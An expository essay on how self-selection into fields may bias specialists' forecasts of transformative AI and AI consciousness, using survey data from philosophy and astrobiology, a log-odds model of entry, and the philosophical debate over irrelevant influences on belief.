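# Correcting for self-selection when specialists forecast AI consciousness and transformative AI

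## Why the views of specialists may not be a fair sample

People who want to know when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy, or whether a computer could be conscious, often ask specialists. Specialists usually know more about these questions than anyone else, but some chose to study them because they already leaned towards one answer. Self-selection occurs when people enter a field, or answer a survey, partly because of what they already believe about its central question. The average view in a field therefore reflects both what its members have learned and the beliefs that drew them in. Correcting for self-selection means estimating how much of that average comes from prior leanings and removing that part, while keeping what the specialists learned.

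Depending on the survey, 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion believe in God, for example, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers. A believer can say that the best-informed philosophers tend to share their view, since philosophers of religion have spent the longest on the arguments for God's existence. An atheist can reply that the subject attracts people who already believe. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, points out that the correlation does not show whether specializing leads to belief or belief leads to specializing.

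De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and how their beliefs had changed over time. About 36% gave their religious identity or a religious experience as a reason for specialising, which looks like self-selection. But 12% had gone from belief to unbelief and 9% had gone the other way, and some of them credited particular arguments. One respondent began to lose their faith while reading Hume's *Dialogues* in their second year. These changes look like learning, although several happened when the person was an undergraduate and had not yet specialised. The survey did not include anyone who had given up both their belief and the subject.

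*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay from an online forum, applies the same worry to AI, arguing that the people who have thought longest about transformative AI are likely to be those who took it seriously to begin with. It also argues that this effect can arise even when people are rational, and a formal model of entry into a field makes that claim precise.

Here, a specialist is someone who has chosen to work on the question at issue or in a field defined by that question. An outsider is someone who answers the same question but has not made it their field, such as a researcher in another discipline, a generalist forecaster or a member of the public.

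### Five causes of a specialist gap

The specialist gap is the observed difference between the answers of specialists and outsiders, whatever its cause. At least five things can produce one.

Even before people study a field, their views about it influence whether they enter it. A programmer who expects human-level AI within ten years has a far stronger reason to retrain as an AI safety researcher than a colleague who expects it in two centuries.

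Learning is the change in belief that comes from studying a subject. A researcher who measures how steadily language models improve with more computing power may come to expect transformative AI sooner. Learning is the part of the gap between specialists and outsiders that outsiders want to hear about, and it can shift beliefs in either direction.

Attrition removes people from a field because of what they have come to believe. Someone who joins a research group on conscious machines, decides that no computer could feel anything and goes back to studying animal cognition will be missing from the next survey of the field. This often removes evidence that specialists have learned something, since the person may have left because of a good argument.

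Specialists who answer a survey may not represent their field, because some decline to take part. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints a reply from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who refused to answer an early questionnaire on machine intelligence and called it "a waste of time". Enthusiasts can also distort a sample if they respond more often than others. In *FAQ*, which answers questions about a large recurring survey of AI researchers, Grace thinks that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, but that there are too few of them to change the results much.

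Pressure within a field affects what people say and, in time, perhaps what they think. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who called research on the welfare of AI systems "premature, and frankly dangerous", so a young researcher hoping for a job in industry might hesitate to give a high estimate. In a community that takes conscious machines for granted, the pressure would be against low estimates.

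These causes are hard to tell apart. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people on the prospects for conscious computers and found that most had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the forum LessWrong, all communities that tend to take the idea seriously. They suggest that people who already cared about the topic may have sought these communities out, that the communities may act as an echo chamber, or that people who engage with the arguments may become more concerned because the arguments are good. They conclude that they cannot determine the direction of causality. Another of their results is similarly ambiguous. When they asked participants to guess the typical answer of their own expert group, those in AI research and policy guessed far too low. Professional pressure could keep people from voicing high estimates, which would make such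 views seem rarer than they are. Or the survey could have attracted people with high estimates, and participants failed to allow for this.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An outsider should discount the part of specialists' views that comes from who chose to enter the field, but keep the part that comes from what they learned there. Better recruitment can reduce nonresponse, but it won't bring back people who have left the field. Anonymity may ease social pressure on what people report, but it won't reverse changes that the pressure has already made to their beliefs.

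### Credence and log-odds

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so that a credence of 20% in a claim means thinking it one chance in five that the claim is true. Percentages are a poor scale for comparing changes of credence, and much of the work on combining forecasts uses log-odds instead. The odds on a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), which for 20% gives 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

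log-odds = ln(p/(1−p))

A credence of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39, 80% has +1.39, and 1% has −4.60.

On the log-odds scale, evidence of a given strength moves everyone by the same amount, whatever their starting credence. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The starting odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Suppose three people with credences of 50%, 20% and 1% all meet a piece of evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true. Each adds ln 4, or 1.39, to their log odds, and they end at 80%, 50% and just under 4%. In percentage points, the first two move by 30 and the third by only about 3, although all three received the same evidence.

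We cannot tell from the size of the specialist gap alone how much of it comes from selection and how much from study. Suppose that specialists on some question average 50% and outsiders 20%, with both averages taken on the log-odds scale, so that the gap is 1.39. If the specialists had the same average as outsiders when they entered the field, and nothing else has affected the gap since, study accounts for all of it. If they already averaged 50% when they entered, the whole gap is a selection shift, which is the difference in average log-odds between entrants to a field and the population they came from, before the entrants have studied anything. But a selection shift of 2.39 and a learning effect of −1.00 would also add up to 1.39. In that case study has made the specialists more sceptical, and an outsider who learned this would have reason to lower their own estimate, even though the specialists'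 average is well above it.

Pieces of evidence can be added together only if they are independent. Specialists read the same papers and talk to one another, so ten who have each moved by 1.39 have not uncovered ten times as much evidence as one.

### The two forecasting questions

The first of the two questions is how likely transformative AI is to exist by a given year. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since changed its name. In 2016 it defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most readers picture something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" that businesspeople talk about. On the six measures of human empowerment and well-being that Muehlhauser charts, the original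 industrial revolution had a larger effect than the Black Death and both world wars.

Surveys often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a stand-in for transformative AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and add the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Half of them gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the others estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

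HLMI could exist for some time before firms put it to use, so it need not arrive at the same time as transformative AI. A third term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets the bar for transformative AI somewhat higher than for AGI, and notes that some prominent voices think AGI is already here while the economic transformation is still to come. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about dates to such differences in definition, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Anyone measuring a specialist gap has to check that both groups answered the same question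 before attributing the difference to self-selection.

The question about consciousness is how likely it is that a digital mind will exist by a given year. Caviola and Saad define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which includes simulated brains as well as AI. They told participants to count only minds that originate from Earth and whose welfare capacity (roughly, how well or badly life can go for them) is at least about that of a typical human. Among other things, they asked how likely it is that such minds will exist by 2040. Dreksler and colleagues asked only about AI systems and set no such threshold. By subjective experience they meant being able to experience things "from a single point of view", including perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain.

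We will eventually find out whether AI is transformative, because people will notice if the economy changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. There will be borderline cases, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how forecasters deal with them. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even with this detailed definition, the panellists were forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

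Forecasts about smaller milestones can be checked sooner. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Sarma and colleagues still count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since a record on small milestones is only indirect evidence of skill on the large question.

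We may never know whether AI systems are conscious, because there is no agreed test. The leading method is to look in AI systems for mechanisms that scientists have tentatively linked to consciousness in humans. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) explains that these mechanisms count as evidence if one assumes computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Many of the people whose forecasts are in dispute disagree about that view. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues the uncertainty may persist even after the systems are in wide use. The AI researchers and members of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues were only a little more hopeful. In both groups, the median respondent put the chance that we could tell at 60%.

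Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 4.5% that digital minds would exist by 2025. That year has passed, and nobody can determine whether any existed by then. Caviola and Saad add that the standard for consciousness can change. AGI has a fairly fixed meaning because it is defined by what humans can do, whereas people can always decide that consciousness requires something the latest system lacks.

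This difference limits what a correction can achieve. When outcomes are known, one can compare a group's forecasts with what happened and adjust for the average error, without knowing which of the five causes produced it. When they are not, one has to estimate the causes separately, from evidence about what people believed before they entered the field, why others left and who declined to answer. Even a perfect measurement of the learning effect would not show that what the specialists learned is true. Outcomes also help a field correct its mistakes. A commenter on *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* objected to its use of string theory as an example, arguing that consensus in physics reliably follows once good evidence becomes available. The objection has some force for transformative AI but much less for consciousness, where a mistaken majority might never observe anything that shows it is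 wrong.

### Who counts as a specialist

Machine-learning researchers are the easiest group to survey and know the technology best. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Only 10.3% of their respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. By the definition used here, most machine-learning researchers are probably closer to well-informed outsiders on the timing of transformative AI, and they are plainly outsiders on consciousness.

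Researchers on AGI and AI safety chose to study transformative AI itself, so they have probably thought about it hardest and are also the most likely to have started with a view. There are few of them, and surveys tend to recruit them through narrow channels. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their expertise also does not cover everything the question involves. How fast firms adopt a technology is a question for economists, and the Forecasting Research Institute includes economists on its panel.

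Claims to expertise on AI consciousness are more scattered. Consciousness scientists know the experimental evidence, but it comes from humans and other animals, and the philosopher Tom McClelland argues that there are limits to extending it to artificial systems. Philosophers of mind have spent decades on whether computation could be enough for experience, but that work doesn't prepare them to predict what engineers will build by 2040. Digital minds researchers work on the exact question, but there are so few of them that Caviola and Saad could recruit only 18 for their survey of informed opinion on digital minds. The rest of the sample consisted of AI and policy researchers, philosophers, cognitive scientists and professional forecasters.

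None of these groups is clearly the right one. The more closely a group's work matches the question, the more chance its members have had to learn about it, but the more their opinions on it are likely to have influenced their decision to join.

One way to reduce the problem is to divide the question into parts. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) asked experts on the capacities of particular systems to judge those capacities, and separately asked 13 consciousness experts how plausible they found each of several stances on consciousness. The model then combined the two sets of answers, so nobody had to say whether a given machine was conscious. This somewhat reduces the influence of people with the strongest prior views about AI. It does not remove self-selection, because the weights on the stances still come from 13 people who chose to study consciousness and may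 have favoured one of those stances before they began.

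## How choosing a field shifts its average belief

A field's average belief can be biased even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* derives this from three conditions. People come across different evidence by chance, which the essay calls evidential luck. They choose what to study roughly by its value of information, meaning how much better they could act if they knew more about it. And that value is higher for people who accept the field's premises. If these conditions hold, the people who enter the field will tend to be those whose evidence happened to favour its premises, even if everyone started with the same beliefs and values.

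Suppose a claim is false, and everyone in a large population starts with a credence of 20% in it. Each person then runs a private test that gives the right answer four times out of five. Everyone updates correctly, so the fifth of people whom the test misleads move up to 50%, and the others move down to about 6%. If the chance of entering the field is proportional to a person's odds on the claim, someone at 50% is sixteen times as likely to enter as someone at 6%, and four fifths of the entrants will be people whom the test misled. Averaged in log-odds, the entrants' credence is 36%, compared with 10% for the whole population.

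The condition about value is the most doubtful of the three. Studying whether transformative AI is coming is most valuable to people who are unsure, and someone already certain gains nothing from it, so firm believers and firm sceptics would both stay away. In a population with a typical credence of 20%, this would still raise the field's average, because people nearer 50% would be the most likely to enter, but it could not raise the average above 50%. Other work fits the essay's condition better. Research on how to control transformative AI is worth more to someone who thinks it likely, and the same goes for research on how to treat digital minds.

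### Would sharing the evidence remove the bias?

A commenter on the essay objected that rational researchers would not stay biased, citing Aumann's agreement theorem. Under the theorem, rational people with the same priors (their credences before seeing any evidence) cannot still disagree if each knows the others' current credences, knows that the others know theirs, and so on. The essay's author replied that this would require researchers to share all their beliefs faster than any of them could form new ones from evidence.

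The objection is partly right. If the whole population in the example compared results before anyone chose a field, everyone would see that four in five tests had gone against the claim. They would all become nearly certain that it was false, leaving no differences of belief to affect who entered. But researchers mostly share evidence with others in their field. Ten typical entrants bring eight favourable results and two unfavourable ones. If they treat these as a random sample, the two unfavourable results cancel two of the favourable ones, and the remaining six each multiply the odds by four. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1,024:1, and the group becomes 99.9% confident in a false claim.

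Perfectly rational researchers who knew exactly how belief affects entry to the field would avoid this mistake. They would expect about 64 favourable results for every unfavourable one if the claim were true, and only four if it were false. Seeing eight favourable results and two unfavourable ones would therefore lower their credence to less than 1%. So the commenter is right about such researchers, but real researchers don't know exactly how belief affects entry, and talking mainly to one another can make their error worse.

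Self-selection is less of a problem when people join a field because of published evidence, since people outside the field can see that evidence too. For example, anyone can look up how much language models improve with more computing power. But if someone joins because a long conversation with a chatbot convinced them that it had feelings, nobody hears from the people who had similar conversations and weren't convinced.

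### A model of entry

How far selection moves a field's average depends on how widely beliefs vary in the population and how strongly they affect the choice of field. Let x be a person's log-odds on the field's central claim, and suppose x is normally distributed in the population with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose also that the chance of entering the field is proportional to exp(βx), which is the person's odds raised to the power β. Belief has no effect on entry when β is 0, and the chance of entering is proportional to the odds when β is 1, as in the example of the private tests.

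Multiplying the population's distribution by the chance of entering gives the distribution among entrants:

density among entrants ∝ exp(−(x−μ)²/2σ²) × exp(βx)

Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(x−μ)²/2σ² + βx = −(x−μ−βσ²)²/2σ² + βμ + β²σ²/2

The last two terms do not contain x, so they only rescale the curve. The result is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of μ + βσ², so the selection shift is βσ².

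If a population's median credence is 20%, μ is −1.39. With a σ of 1.5, about two thirds of people have credences between 5% and 53%. If β is 0.5, someone at 80% is four times as likely to enter the field as someone at 20%. Selection then raises the entrants' mean log-odds by 0.5 × 2.25, or about 1.13, to −0.26. This gives them a median credence of about 44% before any of them has studied the subject. The share of people who think the claim more likely true than false rises from 18% in the population to 43% among the entrants.

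The result is sensitive to both numbers. With the same population median of 20%, the median credence of entrants would be:

| Spread of beliefs (σ) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 65% | 93% |

The shift in a field's average belief grows with the square of the spread in people's initial beliefs. If people already agree, selection cannot shift the average, however strongly belief affects who enters the field. Selection can therefore cause a larger shift on a question like machine consciousness, where people start far apart, than on one where most start with similar views.

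The effects of belief also add up across the stages of a career. If the strength of selection on belief is 0.2 for taking a first course, 0.2 for going on to a doctorate and 0.1 for staying for a research job, the total is again 0.5. None of these filters would look very strong on its own. Publicity can act as another filter. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* points out that outsiders judge expertise by stand-ins such as citations and a confident manner, which researchers have reason to cultivate. If firm believers also attract more attention, the specialists the public hears from will lean further towards the claim than the field does.

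The formula suits small fields best, because exp(βx) can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If one person in a thousand enters at even odds and β is 0.5, the formula gives a probability above 1 only for people who put the odds above a million to one, and few people do. People who enter a field to refute it would lower β, and enough of them could make it negative. The chance of entering also may not rise steadily with belief, since some people study a question because they are unsure of the answer.

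### Adding what specialists learn

Now suppose that study adds the same amount λ, the learning effect, to every entrant's log-odds. The specialists' mean becomes μ + βσ² + λ. If the field is small, the outsiders' mean is still very close to μ, so the specialist gap is

gap = βσ² + λ

A single survey measures only this sum, so it cannot separate the two terms. In the worked example, the gap of 1.13 fits equally well with a β of 0.5 and no learning, or with a β of 1 if study lowers entrants' belief from 70% to 44%.

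In this model, selection and learning both shift the whole distribution of credences without changing its shape, so even a researcher who knew every specialist's exact credence could not separate the two effects. A different entry rule might change the shape. For instance, if only people above some cutoff entered the field, their answers would be less spread out than the population's. But a researcher would already need to know the entry rule to infer anything from that difference.

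### When removing the shift removes evidence

Someone who measured the selection shift exactly would still not know how much of it to subtract. In the example of the private tests, subtracting all of it makes sense because everyone's test was equally good and the people who stayed out have results that the field lacks. This brings the average back to that of the whole population, which reflects both sets of results.

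The case is different if better-informed people have higher credences and are also more likely to enter the field. Suppose that 10% of a population have seen a sound piece of evidence that raises their credence from 20% to 80%, while the other 90% remain at 20%. With β at 0.5, the informed are four times as likely to enter, so they make up 31% of entrants. Entrants' average credence starts at 37%, compared with 25% for the population, which is a selection shift of 0.58. The other entrants see the evidence once they are in the field, which brings all entrants to 80%.

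An outsider who subtracts the shift of 0.58 from the specialists' answer gets 69%, but the correct answer given the evidence was 80%. Nobody in this field had an irrational leaning, and the people who stayed out hadn't seen the evidence and had none against the claim. The correction removed part of what the specialists knew because some of them knew it before they entered the field.

Most real fields probably contain both kinds of entrant. A programmer who uses the newest coding models every day may expect transformative AI sooner for good reasons, and may move into AI research for the same reasons. Another may have wanted to work on intelligent machines since reading science fiction as a child. The two could hold identical credences when they apply for the job, so deciding how much to subtract requires asking why entrants believed what they did, as De Cruz asked philosophers of religion,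 and what the people who stayed out of the field had seen.

### Outsiders are selected too

It is tempting to treat outsiders as a neutral baseline, but some of the people who would have raised their average have left to become specialists. If a share r of the population enters the field, the mean log-odds of those who remain is

μ − βσ² × r/(1−r)

When people join a field, their departure also shifts the average belief of those who remain outside it. This hardly matters for a field that takes one person in a thousand, but it can matter when the comparison group is the pool from which the field recruits. If a fifth of the doctoral students in the worked example became specialists, the median among the rest would fall from 20% to about 16%, and the gap between the two groups would grow from 1.13 to about 1.41. Professional forecasters may show a similar effect. Those who became convinced that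 AI was dangerous might leave to work on AI safety, so the forecasters available for a panel would be less worried.

People who think a question is silly tend not to study it. With β at 0.5, someone who gives the claim a 1% chance is about a tenth as likely to enter the field as someone who gives it 50%. If there is good evidence for the claim, the people at 1% would raise their credence the most once they had seen enough of it, but they are the least likely to look. Their low credence may come from a considered rejection or from never having thought about the question, and a survey that asks only for a number cannot distinguish the two. Removing the selection shift from a field's average moves it back towards the population's average, which includes many dismissals that nobody has checked.

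Another commenter on *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* suggested choosing whom to ask by how much the question influenced their choice of field, which favors people who learned the relevant facts for some other reason. For example, an economist who spent years studying how factories adopted electricity knows a good deal about how technologies spread and did not choose the subject because of a view about AI. However, such people can answer only part of the question.

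### Irrelevant influences on belief

Specialists can also ask whether discovering that temperament or friends drew them to a field should make them less confident in its central claim. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines such an influence as something that has affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true, and notes that De Cruz counts self-selection as an example.

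The standard case comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of that generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements that are true by their meaning and statements that depend on how the world is. Those from Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The worry this raises can be set out as an argument:

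1. A person holds a belief partly because of something that does not bear on its truth.
2. Leaving aside their reasons for the belief, they should therefore think it quite likely that they are mistaken.
3. Anyone who should think this should become less confident.
4. So the person should become less confident.

Showing that a belief has an irrelevant cause is not enough to show that it is likely to be mistaken. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* gives the example of someone who would have believed that the earth is flat if flat-earthers had raised them. That does not undermine their actual belief that it is round. A cause can also be a good reason for a belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen.

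According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement, and that demanding independent proof of one's own reliability leads to doubt about everything. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed a whole population, nobody would disagree, but people who discovered the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. The reason for doubt is evidence of error, and disagreement is only one source of such evidence.

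In Vavova's main example, people in an experiment read data on pet therapy and conclude that it works. They then learn that half of them had seen subliminal images that made them misread the data. A participant cannot reasonably answer, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it does, so I must have been in the other half," because that answer relies on the judgement in doubt. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. They need not revise it merely because they lack independent proof that they are right, since nobody could give such proof for everything they believe.

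On this view, Cohen should be less confident because he judged the two schools equally good before considering the distinction. He could have kept the belief if there had been independent reason to think that Harvard students were more in awe of their teachers. Vavova adds that people generally cannot correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. The same problem arises in the entry model, where a specialist who knows only that belief affects entry does not know whether to subtract 0.1 or 2, or whether their own reasons for joining were good.

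Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, would ask whether the influence made people break their own standards of reasoning. Suppose students at both universities have the same standards but trust their own professors too much. They are like a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair judgement. The pilot should doubt the calculation even if it is correct. But if the universities teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly, Elga thinks the students need not become less confident.

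The natural objection is that at most one set of standards can be right, so each student had at least an even chance of acquiring the wrong one. They have no independent reason to think they were lucky, and therefore no good reason to think so. Elga answers that this last inference would equally support doubting every belief. The coin toss that sent a student to Oxford makes this general doubt more vivid but no stronger.

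In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, Schechter disagrees, arguing that being reliable about a subject is a striking fact and that people have reason to doubt a view that treats striking facts as accidents. Schechter compares a person who believes that a benevolent God gave them correct standards with one who believes that God chose their standards by tossing coins. Neither has independent proof that their standards are right, but the second has more cause for worry because nothing would explain why they were right. A researcher who joined a field after seeing strong evidence can give such an explanation more easily than one who joined because their friends did, even if the latter has reasoned carefully since.

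### The permissivist reply

Permissivists hold that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational conclusion. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers may reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends a version in which people weigh evidence by different standards, several of which can be rational, and argues that irrelevant influences need not worry people about such questions. In outline, the argument runs:

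1. On a permissive question, the best case for lowering confidence rests on the worry that the belief may be false, since it is rational either way.
2. A rule based on that worry would tell people to give up their beliefs on every permissive question, whether or not anything irrelevant had influenced them.
3. If people always had to give up such beliefs, there would be no permissive questions.
4. So if there are permissive questions, the rule is wrong, and people have no good reason to lower their confidence much because of irrelevant influences on them.

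To support the second premise, Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational hermit who considers the arguments for God's existence alone in a cave, free from irrelevant influences, and comes to believe in God. The hermit knows that disbelief would have been just as rational, so anyone who set aside the hermit's reasoning would have no grounds to expect the belief to be true. An opponent can accept this and draw the opposite conclusion, that the hermit should be less confident and that no questions are permissive.

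White presses the point by imagining two pills, one that produces belief in a claim and one that produces disbelief. He asks why, if both beliefs are rational, studying the evidence is any better than taking a pill at random. Schoenfield answers that people expect their own standards to lead to the truth more often than the alternatives, so they have reason to refuse a pill that might override or replace those standards. Schoenfield acknowledges the odd consequence that a person should refuse the pill but need not worry on discovering that they took it long ago. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, finds the appeal to standards initially promising but argues that it does not remove the arbitrariness. In a later talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that on some views the two sides are close to disagreeing only about words.

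Vavova points out that even permissivists can break their own standards, so an irrelevant influence on a belief can still be a sign that they have. Schoenfield agrees and thinks this is more likely for beliefs acquired late. A religious upbringing shapes a person's other beliefs and standards from the start, so these will probably fit together, whereas a view picked up in graduate school may clash with standards the student already had. Permissivism therefore gives specialists the least reason to doubt leanings they had long before they entered a field, which are a large part of what the selection shift measures.

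A researcher might therefore be entitled to keep a belief that outsiders should discount. Schoenfield describes an atheist who accepts that the local priest knows much more about the Bible but does not defer to the priest about whether Jesus performed miracles, because the two weigh evidence differently. Disputes about AI consciousness may often be like this, since people who know the same experiments still disagree about whether computation could ever be enough for experience. If so, an outsider needs to know how specialists weigh evidence as well as how much of it they have.

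Learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief sometimes gives a person reason to investigate further without justifying them in giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023) calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. A specialist in this position could find people who left the field or decided against joining it, and ask what they had seen.

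## Surveys of specialists and outsiders in other fields

Researchers in several other disciplines have measured the gap between specialists and outsiders, and a few have also asked what people believed, or watched how they behaved, before they studied the subject. None of these disciplines is much like AI forecasting, but together they give an idea of how large the gap can get. In philosophy of religion and economics, there is enough information to estimate how much of the gap existed before specialists began their studies.

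### Philosophers and their specialisms

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey was an online poll of professional philosophers on 100 philosophical questions. The organisers invited 7,685 people, about four fifths of them regular staff of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone saw the same 40 main questions. Each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the participants, though anyone could choose to answer more. Participants could accept a view, lean towards it, or give another answer, such as "undecided".

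The organisers matched every question with at least one area of philosophy. They compared people who had named that area as a specialisation with everyone else, excluding "other" answers. The table gives nine of these comparisons with their odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds of an answer among specialists divided by the odds among other philosophers, so a ratio of 1 means both groups were equally likely to give that answer.

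| Area | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion | Design explains why the universe seems fine-tuned for life | 73.7% | 12.5% | 20 |
| Philosophy of religion | Theism | 77.8% | 17.0% | 17 |
| Gender, race and sexuality | Gender is social | 95.3% | 72.4% | 7.7 |
| Aesthetics | Aesthetic value is objective | 75.0% | 52.6% | 2.7 |
| Epistemology | There is a priori knowledge | 82.9% | 79.0% | 1.3 |
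| Philosophy of mind | Physicalism about the mind | 66.6% | 60.8% | 1.3 |
| Philosophy of science | Scientific realism | 76.5% | 84.3% | 0.61 |
| Logic | Classical logic | 54.3% | 73.2% | 0.44 |
| Decision theory | One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 22.7% | 46.1% | 0.34 |

For theism, the specialists' odds are 3.5 to 1 and the other philosophers' odds are about 1 to 5, a ratio of about 17. If nobody had ever changed their mind about God, a gap of this size would require theists to be about 17 times as likely as atheists to take up the philosophy of religion.

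These figures count people rather than average their credences, so the logarithm of 17, about 2.8, is not quite the specialist gap of the entry model. A rough conversion assumes that credences in both groups follow normal curves of the same width on the log-odds scale, and that the people who accept or lean towards theism are those with credences above 50%. The two averages are then 1.72 standard deviations apart. If σ is 2, the gap in average log-odds is 3.4. Selection would have to be strong, but not absurdly strong, to produce all of that gap, with a β of 0.86 compared with 0.5 in the worked example.

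In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. One-boxers take only the closed box, while two-boxers take both because the contents are already fixed. Decision theorists favour two-boxing far more than other philosophers do, and it is hard to see how selection could explain much of this difference. About 40% of all respondents skipped the question or said they did not know it well enough to answer, so many future decision theorists probably had no view on it before they began studying the field. Their study of decision theory seems a more likely cause, although students may also pick up their teachers' view.

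The gap on Newcomb's problem (23.4 percentage points) is almost the same as the gap on whether gender is social (22.9). The odds ratios are quite different, because moving a group from 72% to 95% takes much more evidence than moving one from 46% to 23%.

Most of the gaps are modest. On some questions, such as free will, the organisers found no statistically significant gap. A few of the smaller gaps are probably flukes, since about five of 100 questions would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Specialists also don't always favour the view that outsiders associate with their field. For example, logicians are less attached to classical logic than other philosophers are, perhaps because those who doubt it have more left to work on.

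The organisers take no position on what causes the gaps. They write that in some cases people's views may influence what they specialise in, in others specialising may influence their views, and there may be more complicated interactions. They see a possible case for giving specialists extra weight where specialising shapes their views and not the reverse. But they say that their data do not directly show which way the influence runs, and that the results do not show whether specialist opinion is accurate.

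Their results do offer an indirect clue, though, because philosophers of religion also differ from other philosophers on matters their field does not study. Specialising in the philosophy of religion correlates at 0.18 with accepting capital punishment and at 0.20 with preferring capitalism to socialism, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Studying the ontological argument should not change anyone's mind about capital punishment, so the pattern is consistent with the field attracting religious people who already held these views. Geography may explain part of the pattern, since philosophers working in the United States are more likely to accept both theism and capital punishment.

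The gap on theism has also been stable. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, gives counts from the first PhilPapers Survey, held in 2009. Of 101 philosophers of religion with doctorates, 70 accepted or leaned towards theism and 20 towards atheism. Counting only these two groups, as the organisers did in 2020, 78% were theists, the same share as in 2020. The same calculation gives 15% for the other philosophers with doctorates. If study steadily moved specialists towards or away from their colleagues' view, the gap might have narrowed or widened by 2020, unless each new cohort of entrants restored the old balance.

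### Astrobiologists

People sometimes suspect that astrobiologists already believed in life beyond Earth before entering the field. To test this, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, asked astrobiologists and other scientists in early 2024 whether they agreed that life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. Of the 1,176 astrobiologists they emailed, 521 answered, as did 534 of 1,397 other scientists.

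Of the astrobiologists, 86.6% agreed, compared with 88.4% of the other scientists. The odds ratio is 0.85, with a range of about 0.6 to 1.2 from sampling error alone, so the astrobiologists were not much more inclined to agree than the other scientists. Vickers and colleagues also tested the common belief that physicists are more optimistic about alien life than biologists, and found no significant difference.

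They did find a difference in disagreement. Only 0.4% of the astrobiologists strongly disagreed, compared with 2.4% of the others. These percentages represent about 2 and 13 people, so the exact size of the difference means little, but it is statistically significant. They tentatively conclude that astrobiologists are less likely than other scientists to reject the statement and no more likely to accept it. This pattern would appear if firm sceptics stayed out of astrobiology and belief did not affect whether anyone else entered the field.

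The result depends on who counts as an astrobiologist. Vickers and colleagues suggest that they may have found so little selection because they used a broad definition. It includes chemists who study how life began on Earth, whose research would be just as worthwhile if there were no life elsewhere. Very few participants had careers that assume extraterrestrial life exists. A survey of people who search for signals from other civilisations might have had a different result.

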